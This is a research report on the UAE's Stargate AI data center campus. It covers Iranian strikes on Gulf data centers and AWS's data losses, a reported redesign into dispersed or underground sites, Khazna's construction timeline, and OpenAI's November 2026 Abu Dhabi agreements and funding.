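The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire on 8 April, five days after the video. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) argued the next day that the threat was more than rhetoric, because the IRGC had already struck commercial data centers and still planned to hit similar targets. It also said that the American and allied militaries increasingly rely on AI infrastructure to make decisions, which gives an enemy a military reason to attack it. Reuters' September account mentions no strike on Stargate UAE.

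### Missiles in July and the permanent loss of data

The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. About two weeks later, the IRGC said it had hit what it called Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the IRGC claimed to have used cruise missiles.

Satellite images support part of the claim. The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *卫星图像显示亚马逊巴林数据中心遭伊朗导弹重创* (2026), reported that European Space Agency images showed damage at two Amazon sites, in Zallaq and Askar. The damage was in the same places as in photographs Iran had published. ACLED, which tracks armed conflicts, dated strikes on the Zallaq site to 22 and 24 July and recorded hits on 18 and 21 July at a Bahraini telecoms company's data center that hosted AWS services. A Bloomberg report in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, *مشروعات مراكز البيانات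 الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), also described images of damage at two Amazon sites. The European satellites cannot detect objects smaller than about 10 meters, so their images can confirm heavy damage but not that Iran "destroyed" the sites.

On 15 September AWS told customers that it had permanently lost any data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three availability zones in the UAE. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections, far enough from the other zones that a fire or flood should not affect them all. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised news "in the coming months", with an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

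Services had been disrupted for more than six months by then. Most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. AWS said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring what customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). Geo News and Markovic both attribute the losses to the drone strikes in March. The July missiles may have caused some of the damage in Bahrain, but AWS's whole region there had been offline since April.

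The losses also show that spreading computers over several sites gives limited protection. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reported that the damage in Bahrain reached several zones and exceeded what AWS had designed its services to withstand. Designs that rely on several zones assume that failures are mostly unrelated. If each of three zones had a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. But an enemy can attack all three in the same week, which makes that calculation of little use. The UAE has far more room to separate sites than Bahrain, which is only about 50 kilometers long, but Iranian missiles can reach all of the UAE.

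### The redesign that Reuters reported

Reuters reported the revised plan on 11 September, citing six anonymous sources, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who had heard about the discussions. The sources said Emirati officials had started reviewing the plans soon after Iran began firing at the Gulf states.

The six did not all confirm every change. The table shows how many people supported each one.

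| Change | Sources |
|---|---|
| A network of data centers across the UAE would probably replace the single 10-square-mile campus | Four people |
| Officials were considering building some facilities underground | The same four |
| The redesign would include drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment | Three people |
| The first phase would continue as planned, with some changes to protect it from air attack | An industry executive and one other person |
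| Facilities for the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains | The same two |
| Builders would probably use blast-resistant concrete and add backup power and cooling | One person |

Reuters could not determine how close the authorities were to finalizing a new master plan, or how much the changes would affect the cost and schedule.

G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the details were "subject to continuous review" to meet the security and resilience standards expected of critical infrastructure. The company neither confirmed nor denied the redesign, and both of its statements could be true if the first buildings were on schedule while officials reconsidered the later ones. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" for the UAE, almost the same answer it had given Bloomberg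 a few days earlier when asked about the war in general. Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and the Emirati technology ministry did not respond, and SoftBank declined to comment.

How much of OpenAI's cluster would stay near Al Dhafra depends on what "first phase" means. Khazna and others sometimes use the term for the first two buildings, which total 200 megawatts, but Reuters uses it for all of Stargate UAE. If Reuters's sources also meant all of Stargate UAE, the whole cluster would stay and only the campus's other 4 gigawatts would move. If they meant the first two buildings, the remaining 800 megawatts of Stargate UAE could also be built elsewhere.

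Some later coverage blurred this distinction. The $30bn in Stan's (2026) headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, is Reuters' price for Stargate UAE, the part Reuters expected to continue as planned. Stan did note that The Next Web had not independently confirmed the new plan. Semafor's headline on 14 September, *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026), presented a possibility as a decision. Both articles drew on Reuters, so neither is independent evidence for the redesign.

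### One large site or several smaller ones

The original campus was to cover 26 square kilometers, enough room to space the buildings so that one missile would not destroy several of them. But the buildings would probably still share high-voltage lines, substations and perhaps cooling water, and an attack on any of those could shut down many buildings. Separate sites remove most of these shared weak points, and Iran would also need to find and attack each site.

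But separate sites need more equipment in total. Suppose a campus needs ten large cooling units and keeps two spares. If the owner divides it into five sites with two units each, and wants every site to keep running when any two of its units fail, it needs ten spares instead of two. The same applies to transformers and generators, and each site also needs its own guards and technicians.

Air defenses are harder to spread across several sites than computers are. One group of interceptors and radars could cover a square 5 kilometers across, but it could not protect sites at opposite ends of the country from low-flying drones. The UAE would have to buy more interceptors or leave some sites with less protection.

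A network of sites may be easier to supply with electricity than a single campus, because several gigawatts are hard to find in one place. Power executives doubted OpenAI's 5-gigawatt plans in 2024 for the same reason. Four 1-gigawatt sites would avoid drawing all the power through one part of the Emirati grid, though the country would still have to generate just as much.

The largest technical loss would be in training. In each training step, groups of chips process different batches of data and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. The groups then combine their calculations before the next step begins. If half the chips are at another site, a slow connection between the sites can leave all of them idle.

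Storing one 2-byte adjustment for each parameter in a trillion-parameter model takes 2 terabytes. Sending the adjustments one way over a 10-terabit-per-second connection would take 1.6 seconds, and a training step may last only a few seconds. Inside a data center, each GB300 chip can have its own 800-gigabit-per-second connection. For 50,000 chips, that adds up to 40,000 terabits per second, 4,000 times the capacity of the 10-terabit connection.

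Distance itself is a minor problem in a country as small as the UAE, since light crosses 250 kilometers of optical fiber in a little over a millisecond. Engineers can lay more fiber, compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, though the model can learn less well if they do so too rarely. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers in 2023, and Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia, about 700 miles apart, to train models together. Splitting a campus therefore makes very large training runs more expensive and complicated but doesn't prevent them.

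Splitting computing across sites hampers inference much less. One GB300 rack has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold several copies of a trillion-parameter model, so it can answer a request without exchanging data with another site. A user who waits several seconds for an answer will not notice an extra millisecond. If a site fails, the operator can send its requests to other sites with spare capacity.

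OpenAI would lose little if later buildings went elsewhere, because Stargate UAE was intended mainly for inference. A single 1-gigawatt site would also be large enough for major training runs. With the chips Epoch AI expects, it would provide about twice as much computing as OpenAI's Abilene site did in late 2026. Putting later buildings elsewhere would matter more to a company that wanted several gigawatts for one training run, but G42 had not announced any such customer.

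Using several sites also makes security harder. A company that runs its models at five sites has to keep copies of them at all five, which gives thieves more places to attack. American officials would have more buildings to inspect when checking where the chips are and who is using them.

### Building underground

Data centers already operate in disused mines, caves and Cold War bunkers in the United States, Europe and China. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains. Ras Al Khaimah is close to the Strait of Hormuz and nearer than Abu Dhabi to the Iranian coast, so air defenses there would have less time to react.

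Building a data center inside a mountain can protect its computers from a direct hit, but its coolers and power lines remain exposed. A 100-megawatt data center has to release about 100 megawatts of heat outside, and its electricity has to come in from the surface. The computers might therefore survive an attack but be unusable for months. That may be acceptable for sensitive government data, because the owner mainly needs to keep the data, but a company renting chips to answer ChatGPT requests earns nothing from them while they are switched off.

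This may explain why Reuters' sources mentioned mountains only for the most sensitive facilities. A government system for military data might need a few megawatts, while the unbuilt part of the campus would need thousands.

Stronger buildings would not necessarily make the project much more expensive, because most of the money is spent on computers. Epoch AI estimates that land, buildings and utility connections cost $12 billion per gigawatt. If protection added 20 percent to that, the total cost per gigawatt would rise by $2.4 billion, or about 6 percent. Tunneling could add far more, and the $2.4 billion excludes interceptors, which the Emirati armed forces might pay for.

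### Has the Gulf become too risky?

The war gave critics of building so much computing in the Gulf a direct precedent. The danger of a military attack on an American company's data center had been hypothetical, but by September 2026 AWS had lost customers' data in two Gulf countries. The potential losses at Stargate UAE are also large. Epoch AI's estimate of $7.6 billion for the first 200 megawatts implies an investment of about $3.8 billion in each of the first two buildings once they are full of chips.

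Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, expects the largest cloud companies to redistribute their data centers around the world as a hedge. Ma told Bloomberg that Gulf funds could pay for buildings and supply electricity, but the projects risked becoming high-tech real estate without servers unless those companies made long-term commitments. This was a particular problem for the UAE–US AI Campus, where 4 of the 5 gigawatts still needed tenants.

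Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had marketed themselves as safe havens. He considered stronger protection "vitally necessary" to reassure partners and investors. On this view, the Gulf's AI plans could continue if sites were better protected.

Builders and investors had not abandoned those plans by September. State-backed companies in the UAE kept working on the campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, الاقتصادية reported. Khazna said it had seen no slowdown in customer demand or confidence, though it has an interest in saying so. In Saudi Arabia, the AI company Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from local and foreign investors for data centers and still planned more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. A large private equity firm, unnamed in the report,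 was looking for Gulf data centers to buy and resell at a higher price.

American companies' decisions are better evidence, because these companies can build elsewhere. After its losses in Bahrain and the UAE, Amazon announced that it would provide up to 50 megawatts in a Saudi AI zone by 2028. Microsoft said that its new Saudi data centers would open to customers in November 2026. Both companies were still willing to build in the region, but Amazon's 50 megawatts is only 1 percent of the planned capacity of the UAE–US AI Campus. OpenAI scaled back its plans for other international Stargate sites but continued in Abu Dhabi.

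A managing director at FTI Capital Advisors, which advises data center operators in the region, said the war had not deterred local investors. He said some international investors were proceeding at almost the same pace as before, while others preferred to wait and see.

Abu Dhabi can also pay for a lot itself. MGX raised $49 billion in July 2026 for one of the largest funds ever devoted to AI deals. This money gives American AI companies a reason to stay on good terms with the emirate, but it does not have to go into Gulf data centers. The Taweelah C power plant secured financing in November, but its customer is Abu Dhabi's state utility, so the deal does not show that lenders would back a data center near an air base.

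Who is willing to proceed could depend on insurance. Ordinary commercial property policies usually exclude war damage, so owners have to buy separate cover or accept the risk. Lenders often require insurance before they release money. The Emirati state could choose to absorb a loss of several billion dollars, but a cloud company would have to justify the same risk to its shareholders. If G42 owns both the buildings and the chips, most of the direct loss from an attack would fall on the Emirati side. OpenAI would lose the use of the computers and need capacity elsewhere, which may be hard to find at short notice.

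The threat remained at the end of the year. In late November, Mohsen Rezaei, the chief of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could attack American-linked data centers in the Middle East if the United States ordered new strikes. He predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE equal little more than 1 percent of the computing power capacity that Epoch AI tracked worldwide in late 2026, so losing them would not come close to causing such a crisis. A campaign against many Gulf data centers could do more harm, especially if investors began to doubt plans for much larger ones. *Middle East War* (Nandkeolyar, Pavithran and colleagues 2026) reported that in early December US-Iran talks were deadlocked and Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen were attacking Riyadh, the Saudi capital.

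## Building the first 200 megawatts, June 2025 to December 2026

Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, began clearing land for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE in June 2025. In December 2026 it announced that it had finished both buildings and was starting to test them. Khazna's owners had already missed a third-quarter target, and about three weeks remained to meet the original promise of a 2026 launch. Nobody had reported any chips inside the buildings.

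### From cleared land to finished buildings

The US Department of Commerce announced the groundbreaking on 15 May 2025, but Epoch AI dates the first land clearing to 9 June. Planning seems to have started much earlier. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* quotes Khazna's chief executive, Hassan Alnaqbi, speaking in October 2025 of what the company had achieved "in just 12 months". If the 12 months is exact, work began in October 2024, seven months before the public announcement and at about the time G42 executives raised the 5-gigawatt figure with CSIS.

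By mid-October 2025 the site had huge concrete foundations, more than half a dozen cranes and 3,500 workers, according to The Circuit's *UAE’s Stargate AI project takes shape in partnership with U.S*. A satellite image from 16 November shows both buildings partly complete.

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who runs the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, gave more figures at an investment conference on 5 December, which Kamel reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. He said more than 5,000 workers were now on site and had poured over 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, which works out at about 60 truckloads a day since June. He also said the steelwork weighed 1.5 times as much as the Eiffel Tower, which is about 11,000 tonnes if he was counting only the tower's iron. Mubadala invests in G42, and nobody independent has checked these figures, but the satellite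 image confirms that the buildings were going up quickly.

Kamel also said the campus covers 19.2 square kilometers, or 7.4 square miles. The Commerce Department and Alnaqbi had both put it at 10 square miles, or 26 square kilometers, and the gap is too large to come from rounding. Alnaqbi said the larger area would include room for industry, research and logistics, so the smaller figure may cover only the land for data centers. The planners may also have redrawn the boundary during 2025. The 26-square-kilometer figure has better support, but it may be out of date.

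Work continued during the war with Iran. On 8 December 2026, at the technology trade show GITEX Global, Khazna announced that it had completed major construction stages at the pair of buildings in Abu Dhabi and at its 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, according to Al-Ittihad's *«جي 42» تستكمل مرحلة إنشائية رئيسة في مجمّع الذكاء الاصطناعي الإماراتي الأميركي* (2026). Khazna also made announcements at the show in 2024 and 2025, so it may have completed the Abu Dhabi work some weeks earlier and waited to announce it there.

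The December reports refer to the UAE–US AI Campus. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that by September the project had stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase.

### How Khazna saved time

Khazna designed the facility, ordered the equipment and built at the same time, whereas a developer would normally finish each step before starting the next. G42 (2025) called this a "design-to-build" approach in an October progress update. Construction of the structure was already "well advanced", while engineers were still finalizing the electrical, cooling and plumbing systems.

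Pouring foundations before the design is complete can save months, because a foundation depends on the building's size and weight, not on the route of every pipe. But if engineers later choose heavier racks or larger cooling pipes, crews may have to strengthen floors or cut new openings. The partners had named the chips in May 2025, so Khazna's engineers knew roughly how much power and cooling each rack would need, which reduced this risk.

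Khazna also ordered equipment early. Large transformers, generators and cooling machines can take a year or more to arrive, and one missing transformer can leave a finished hall without power. G42 reported that the project had procured all its "long-lead" equipment by October 2025, four months after land clearing began. The first cooling and ventilation equipment was only then starting to arrive, so for most items "procured" probably meant ordered rather than delivered. Ordering early commits money before the design is final, which is easier for a developer with state-backed owners than for one waiting for a bank loan.

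The third way to save time was to build parts of the data center in factories. G42 said factories had begun producing "key modular components" but did not specify which ones. In data centers these are often electrical rooms or sets of pumps that a factory assembles on a steel frame, tests and sends by truck, so that crews only have to put them in place and connect them. The factory can work while crews are still building the foundations, and fewer electricians have to work in the same rooms at once. Khazna said modular design also shortened construction and reduced waste at two smaller Abu Dhabi projects, according to w.media's *Khazna expands footprint with two new data centers in Abu Dhabi* (2025). However, a design error in one module is likely to appear in all its copies.

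This way of building made the design hard to change when the war began in February 2026. Khazna had already poured much of the concrete and bought the main equipment, so any extra protection had to fit around existing structures. That may be one reason Reuters' sources expected only modest changes to the first phase.

Khazna built quickly, but others had built faster, some of them on larger sites, although Alnaqbi doubted that anyone elsewhere in the world could match its speed. Khazna took 18 months from land clearing to the December announcement, and the buildings were not yet operating. Large AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have taken from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

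### Promised dates

G42's partners and owners gave several dates for the first 200 megawatts. The table compares them with the position on 8 December 2026.

| Date of statement | Promise | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Live in 2026 | Testing starting, 23 days left |
| December 2025 | "In place and ready" in the third quarter of 2026 | Missed, or met late if it meant only the buildings |
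| June 2026 | Operational before the end of the year | Testing starting, 23 days left |
| September 2026 | Running in the fourth quarter | Testing starting, 23 days left |

The May 2025 promise set the loosest deadline, and G42 was still using it that autumn. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 official, said in October that the 200 megawatts "should come online next year", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Al Mubarak's December target was at least three months earlier than that deadline. Six months later, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) again gave the end of the year as the date, and in September Khazna told Bloomberg it still planned to start in the fourth quarter.

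The third-quarter target therefore slipped by more than two months, even if Al Mubarak meant only that the buildings would be finished. None of the companies has explained the delay. The war is an obvious possible cause, since it began between Al Mubarak's speech and the June report, but Khazna had been late on a similar project before the war.

### The delays in Ajman

Khazna's data center in Ajman has 20 halls of 5 megawatts each, for a total of 100 megawatts, half the combined capacity of the first two Abu Dhabi buildings. Alnaqbi's *Khazna Announces the UAE's First AI-Optimized Data Center* (2025) reports that Khazna had broken ground by October 2024 and expected to finish within 15 months and open by the third quarter of 2025. MEED's *Khazna expects to build more 100MW-scale data centres* (2024) put the cost at about $272 million and named the British firm Laing O'Rourke as the builder.

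Work on Khazna's Ajman site seemed to be going well in the spring of 2025. MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* reported that Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But the third quarter passed without an opening, and in October S&P Global (2025) gave the second half of 2026 as the new date. By April 2026, Jain's market research profile, *Khazna QAJ1 Ajman Data Center Project*, forecast a December opening, possibly for only the first 30 megawatts. Nagraj reported that when Khazna made its announcement on 8 December, it was still only "set to deliver" the site.

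At Ajman, delivery was expected about 20 months after the steel was completed. A data center can look nearly finished from outside or in satellite images while most of the electrical and cooling work remains, so the 2025 pictures from Abu Dhabi were weak evidence that Khazna would finish on time.

Epoch AI took the Ajman delay into account when it forecast that both sites would be operating by December 2026. It judged that the Abu Dhabi buildings were three to six months behind Ajman in November 2025 but progressing faster. Epoch predicted the end of construction well, but testing in Abu Dhabi was only beginning a week after the 1 December date in its timeline. Abu Dhabi caught up with Ajman even though Ajman had broken ground about a year earlier. Khazna may have learned from its mistakes in Ajman, or it may have given priority to the project that two presidents had unveiled.

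The war may have slowed both projects in 2026, though it cannot have caused Ajman to miss its 2025 date. In November 2026, MEED reported that the conflict had seriously disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which ships must pass through to reach the Gulf ports of Abu Dhabi and Ajman. Importers can avoid the strait by unloading at Fujairah, on the country's east coast, and sending goods by road, but this takes more time and money.

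In November 2025 Microsoft and G42 announced that Khazna would provide a further 200 megawatts in the UAE before the end of 2026. This project is easy to confuse with the first phase of Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, which has the same size and deadline. Jain wrote in April 2026 that the companies had not confirmed where the additional capacity would be. Microsoft is the anchor tenant at Ajman, but that site is too small to hold all of it.

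### What remains before the capacity is live

The two buildings were "entering" commissioning on 8 December, according to Telecompaper. In this stage, engineers test the power, cooling and computers before regular use. They usually start with single machines, such as a pump or a generator, then test each system, and finally run all the building's systems together.

Much of this can happen without any chips. Engineers bring in load banks, large electric heaters that draw as much power and give off as much heat as the computers will. They then cut the main supply to test the backup power. They also flush the liquid-cooling pipes, because a few grains of grit can block the narrow channels that cool each chip. For buildings of 100 megawatts, the full set of tests normally takes weeks or months. December is mild in Abu Dhabi, so the cooling system will not face its hardest test until the summer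 of 2027.

Next, technicians have to connect about 1,400 racks of computers to power, cooling and the network, then run them hard for days to find faulty parts. After that, the operators can install their software and start moving work to the site.

No public source shows that anyone had installed chips by 8 December. The first Nvidia shipments under the 2025 partnership had reached the UAE about six months earlier, but nothing in the reports links them to these buildings. Epoch AI's November figure of zero working capacity doesn't settle the matter, because satellite images don't show equipment inside a building. Khazna could also be installing racks in some halls while it tests others.

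Whether the partners deliver in 2026 as promised may depend on what they count as "live". Khazna rents out space, so it could reasonably consider its work complete once it hands over a tested hall, but OpenAI can't use the hall until the chips are running. If G42 declares the 200 megawatts live at the end of December, it could mean either that the halls are ready or that the computers are running.

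### The next phase and the date for 1 gigawatt

G42 hopes to finish all of Stargate UAE by about October 2028. Alnaqbi said in October 2025 that Khazna was aiming for "full build-out of the entire cluster" within three years, and that the cluster had five phases. The National took this to mean 1 gigawatt, which would be five phases of 200 megawatts. Alnaqbi gave the target orally, and G42's written update that day gave no date for anything beyond the first 200 megawatts. Varghese reported in *New update on Stargate UAE* that the full timeline was unconfirmed.

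Epoch AI is more optimistic than the builder, with a median estimate of January 2028 for reaching 1 gigawatt. It assumes eight more 100-megawatt buildings, each taking a year and a half to build, like the first two. If all eight had started in December 2025, the cluster could have reached 1 gigawatt by the third quarter of 2027. Epoch AI added a few months because it thought it more realistic that Khazna would stagger the starts over several months, as the builders did at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

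Khazna's December announcement makes that estimate look too early. At the same pace, the last building would have had to start by July 2026 for all of them to be ready by January 2028. But Telecompaper reported in December 2026 that mobilization for the next phase was only "getting underway". During mobilization, contractors bring workers, machines and site offices to a project, before most of the building begins. Unless Khazna had already started some of the other buildings without announcing it, eight buildings would not be ready until about July 2028, even if they all began in January 2027.

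G42 can still meet its own target, but only if Khazna starts all eight buildings by about April 2027. If each needs as many workers as the first two did, around 20,000 people would be on site at once. If Khazna instead started a 200-megawatt phase every six months from January 2027, it would finish the fifth in January 2030, long after the target. These dates cover only the buildings, which the partners would still have to test and fill with chips.

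Khazna has not published the size, cost or completion date of the next phase. Its location is uncertain, since Emirati officials were considering spreading later data centers over several sites. It is also unclear whether the next phase is for OpenAI. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported that G42 was in advanced talks with other American companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD.

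## OpenAI's use of Emirati data centers and its November 2026 agreements

OpenAI has not announced a lease, price or contract length for Stargate UAE. By November 2026, it was already running its models on other computers in the UAE. That month, it signed four agreements with Abu Dhabi's government and government-linked companies, while Abu Dhabi funds were discussing investing up to $10 billion in OpenAI.

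### Operator, tenant or customer

Since May 2025, G42 has said that it would build the cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* repeated this in October 2026. As operators, OpenAI and Oracle would run the computers, but at least three arrangements are possible for who owns them and who pays whom.

| If OpenAI is | It pays for | Owner of the chips | If OpenAI leaves early |
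|---|---|---|---|
| A tenant of Khazna | Space, power and cooling | OpenAI | Khazna has empty halls, and OpenAI has chips to move or sell |
| A customer of Oracle | Computing | Oracle, or G42 with Oracle running them | Oracle has to find another customer or absorb the cost |
| A customer of G42 | Computing | G42 | G42 has idle chips as well as the buildings |

Epoch AI favors the third arrangement or something close to it. It lists the chips as "likely" G42's and OpenAI as their user, but cites no contract. This is plausible for now because G42 has its own permission to buy Nvidia chips, but its exemption from export licensing expires in April 2027.

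OpenAI would owe the data center's owner far more if it rented the computers than if it brought its own chips. At Epoch AI's rates, the first 200 megawatts would cost about $5.2 billion for servers and networks and $2.4 billion for land, buildings and utility connections. If the owner recovered the cost of servers and networks over five years and the rest over fifteen, a customer renting the computers would pay about $1.2 billion a year before electricity, interest and profit. The same customer would pay about $6 billion a year for the full gigawatt. A tenant that brought its own chips would pay about $160 million a year for the first 200 megawatts, with the same exclusions.

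Company accounts may eventually reveal more about OpenAI's use of Emirati data centers. OpenAI is private and doesn't have to publish accounts, but it plans to list its shares in 2027, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). Its prospectus would have to describe any large commitments to buy computing. Oracle is already listed and reports the total value of its unfulfilled contracts, but that total doesn't show how much one site in Abu Dhabi contributes.

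### The four agreements of 2 November

Sam Altman met Abu Dhabi's crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed, on 2 November 2026, and the crown prince then watched the signing of four agreements. The state news agency's account, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, gives no prices and does not mention Stargate UAE.

The government agreement concerns permits and certificates. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its policies and regulations into a form that software can read, so that AI systems can help officials check applications against them. For example, if a rule requires a health certificate for a certain food, the system could check an importer's documents for one. Each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*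 (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the food safety authority is already using the first version for food imports.

Tracing each result to a rule makes mistakes easier to catch, since an official can read the rule and disagree. But if the conversion drops an exception, every application that depends on that exception will get the wrong assessment. Officials may also stop checking closely once the system has been right a few hundred times. The announcement gives no error rates for the food import pilot, which is a fairly low-stakes place to start.

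The energy agreement is with ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company. ADNOC will use Frontier, a platform OpenAI launched in February for building and managing AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ADNOC signs deal with OpenAI and G42 to deploy Frontier AI agents* that the first job is planning how to develop oil and gas fields. ADNOC says the system could reduce the time needed to produce a plan from months to hours. Later agents would analyze prices, demand and profit margins before the company extracts the oil. The multi-year agreement includes cybersecurity work and staff training, but the companies have not given a rollout date.

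Under the investment agreement, the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala will use OpenAI's models to find investments and assess their risks. Mubadala is also a founding partner of MGX, which owns part of OpenAI. Mubadala could therefore use OpenAI's models to judge OpenAI's competitors.

The last agreement, between OpenAI and G42's subsidiary Inception42, runs for five years and is the only one with a published length. The two companies will promote AI in government, business and education and build products for large Emirati organizations. OpenAI provides models and engineers, while Inception42 provides consultants and its experience of applying AI. Inception42 is also a party to the ADNOC and Mubadala agreements. Through these agreements, G42 helps OpenAI find and serve customers in the UAE, and it also provides the computers for ADNOC.

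These agreements commit OpenAI to serving Emirati customers but not to renting any part of the campus. They should still increase demand for computing in the country.

### What local inference covers

OpenAI began keeping some Emirati customers' data in the UAE in November 2025. Cabral (2025), in *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*, reported that companies could store their data there at no extra charge. Storing data in the country does not determine where the model processes it. According to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*, OpenAI at the time named G42, Mubadala and several universities among the users of its technology.

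In 2026 OpenAI added inference residency, which also keeps the model's processing of requests in the UAE. tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live* reported that the only other regions with it are the United States and Europe. It is available to eligible business, education and software-developer customers, but not to people with ordinary ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* guarantees only that GPU work on customer content stays in the region. Before a model can answer a question about an attached file, other steps, such as identifying the user, choosing a server and extracting the file's text, may run on ordinary processors elsewhere. The text of a confidential PDF could therefore leave the UAE briefly, even though the model processing it is inside the country. Web searches and connected apps are subject to their own providers' rules.

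Local customers also get fewer models and features. At launch they could use only GPT-5.2. OpenAI later listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna for ChatGPT, but still not image generation or its productivity application, ChatGPT Work. The list did not include GPT-6 Astra, which Deutscher described in November as the company's most capable general-purpose model. ADNOC may have negotiated different terms for Frontier.

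The main reason for wanting local processing is legal. tbreak pointed to requirements in government, health care and finance that data stay in the country. Fast Company Middle East's *The Gulf’s AI maturity test, according to OpenAI* reports that compliance teams at Gulf banks also tend to ask where a supplier processes their data once they know where it will be stored. Governments also want local processing because their services can keep working if an undersea cable breaks and their records are less exposed to foreign courts.

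That last protection is weaker than it looks because OpenAI is an American company, and a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, lets American investigators demand data that such companies control, wherever they store it. Processing data in the UAE also makes it easier for the Emirati authorities to obtain. For a ministry, this access is the purpose of the service, but employees of a private company might not want it.

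The war with Iran has added a risk of data loss. OpenAI keeps backups of this content in the same region, and Amazon customers permanently lost data they had stored only in Bahrain. To protect against a similar loss, a customer would need a copy abroad, which data localization rules may forbid.

OpenAI does not name the data centers that run the service. The November announcement refers only to "GPUs within UAE data centres", and Stanciuc wrote that G42 would provide the computing for ADNOC. Stargate UAE can't have been running the service when the agreements were signed, because Khazna had not yet begun commissioning its first two buildings. tbreak relayed a premature report that the cluster was starting to come online.

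Microsoft's Emirati data centers are one likely location. OpenAI and G42 planned in 2023 to run OpenAI's models for the region on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft already had thousands of Nvidia chips in the country. G42's other data centers are another possibility. In either case the service could start small, because five megawatts would power about 30 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips, enough to run many copies of a large model.

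### Emirati money in OpenAI

The Abu Dhabi investment company MGX had already invested in OpenAI and in its American Stargate venture, though OpenAI did not announce how much MGX contributed to the venture.

In October 2026 OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that MGX was discussing a group of UAE funds that might provide up to $10 billion of it, and that the American investment firm BlackRock was also in talks. OpenAI presented a fixed valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, although a lead investor normally negotiates the price of such a round.

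Investors resisted, and by the end of October OpenAI had cut its target to about $20 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. On 6 November it received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, but Deutscher wrote that the sources had not named the investors, so it is unclear whether any of the money was Emirati. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* that the company was still struggling to close the round in early December.

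Ten billion dollars would buy less than 1 percent of OpenAI at either valuation, too little to give Abu Dhabi much voting power. But it would be half of a $20 billion round, and if OpenAI is short of willing investors, it has reason to keep its largest ones happy.

OpenAI signed the four agreements four days before the $11 billion arrived, which invites suspicion that the two were linked. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) mentions the agreements and the regional funds' talks together but does not report that one depended on the other. OpenAI had been selling to Emirati organizations for at least a year by then, so it had ordinary commercial reasons to sign.

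### Circular deal or ordinary project finance

This arrangement could concern people who worry about circular financing. MGX invests in OpenAI, which uses the money to pay G42 for computing. G42 is a founding partner of MGX, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both. ADNOC and Mubadala add a second loop, because these Abu Dhabi state companies would pay OpenAI for services that run on G42's computers. Each payment counts as investment or revenue, even if little money comes from outside this group of companies.

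This can hide weak demand, since a tenant that depends on its landlord's money isn't evidence that anyone else wants the space. It also concentrates losses, because if OpenAI had to cut its spending, MGX's shares would lose value at about the same time as G42 lost the main user of its new buildings. Such a cut is conceivable, given that OpenAI had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter, Landymore reported, and told investors in September that its annualized revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier.

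However, suppliers often invest in their customers, and OpenAI has much larger deals of this kind. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $30 billion from Nvidia and $50 billion from Amazon, together with agreements for computing from both. Infrastructure projects also commonly have the same owners on both sides of a contract. The companies behind a gas export terminal, for instance, may own the fields that supply it and sign long contracts to use it. Lenders accept this because the contracts oblige the users to pay whether or not they need the capacity. Abu Dhabi would also keep the buildings and power connections, which it could rent to someone else.

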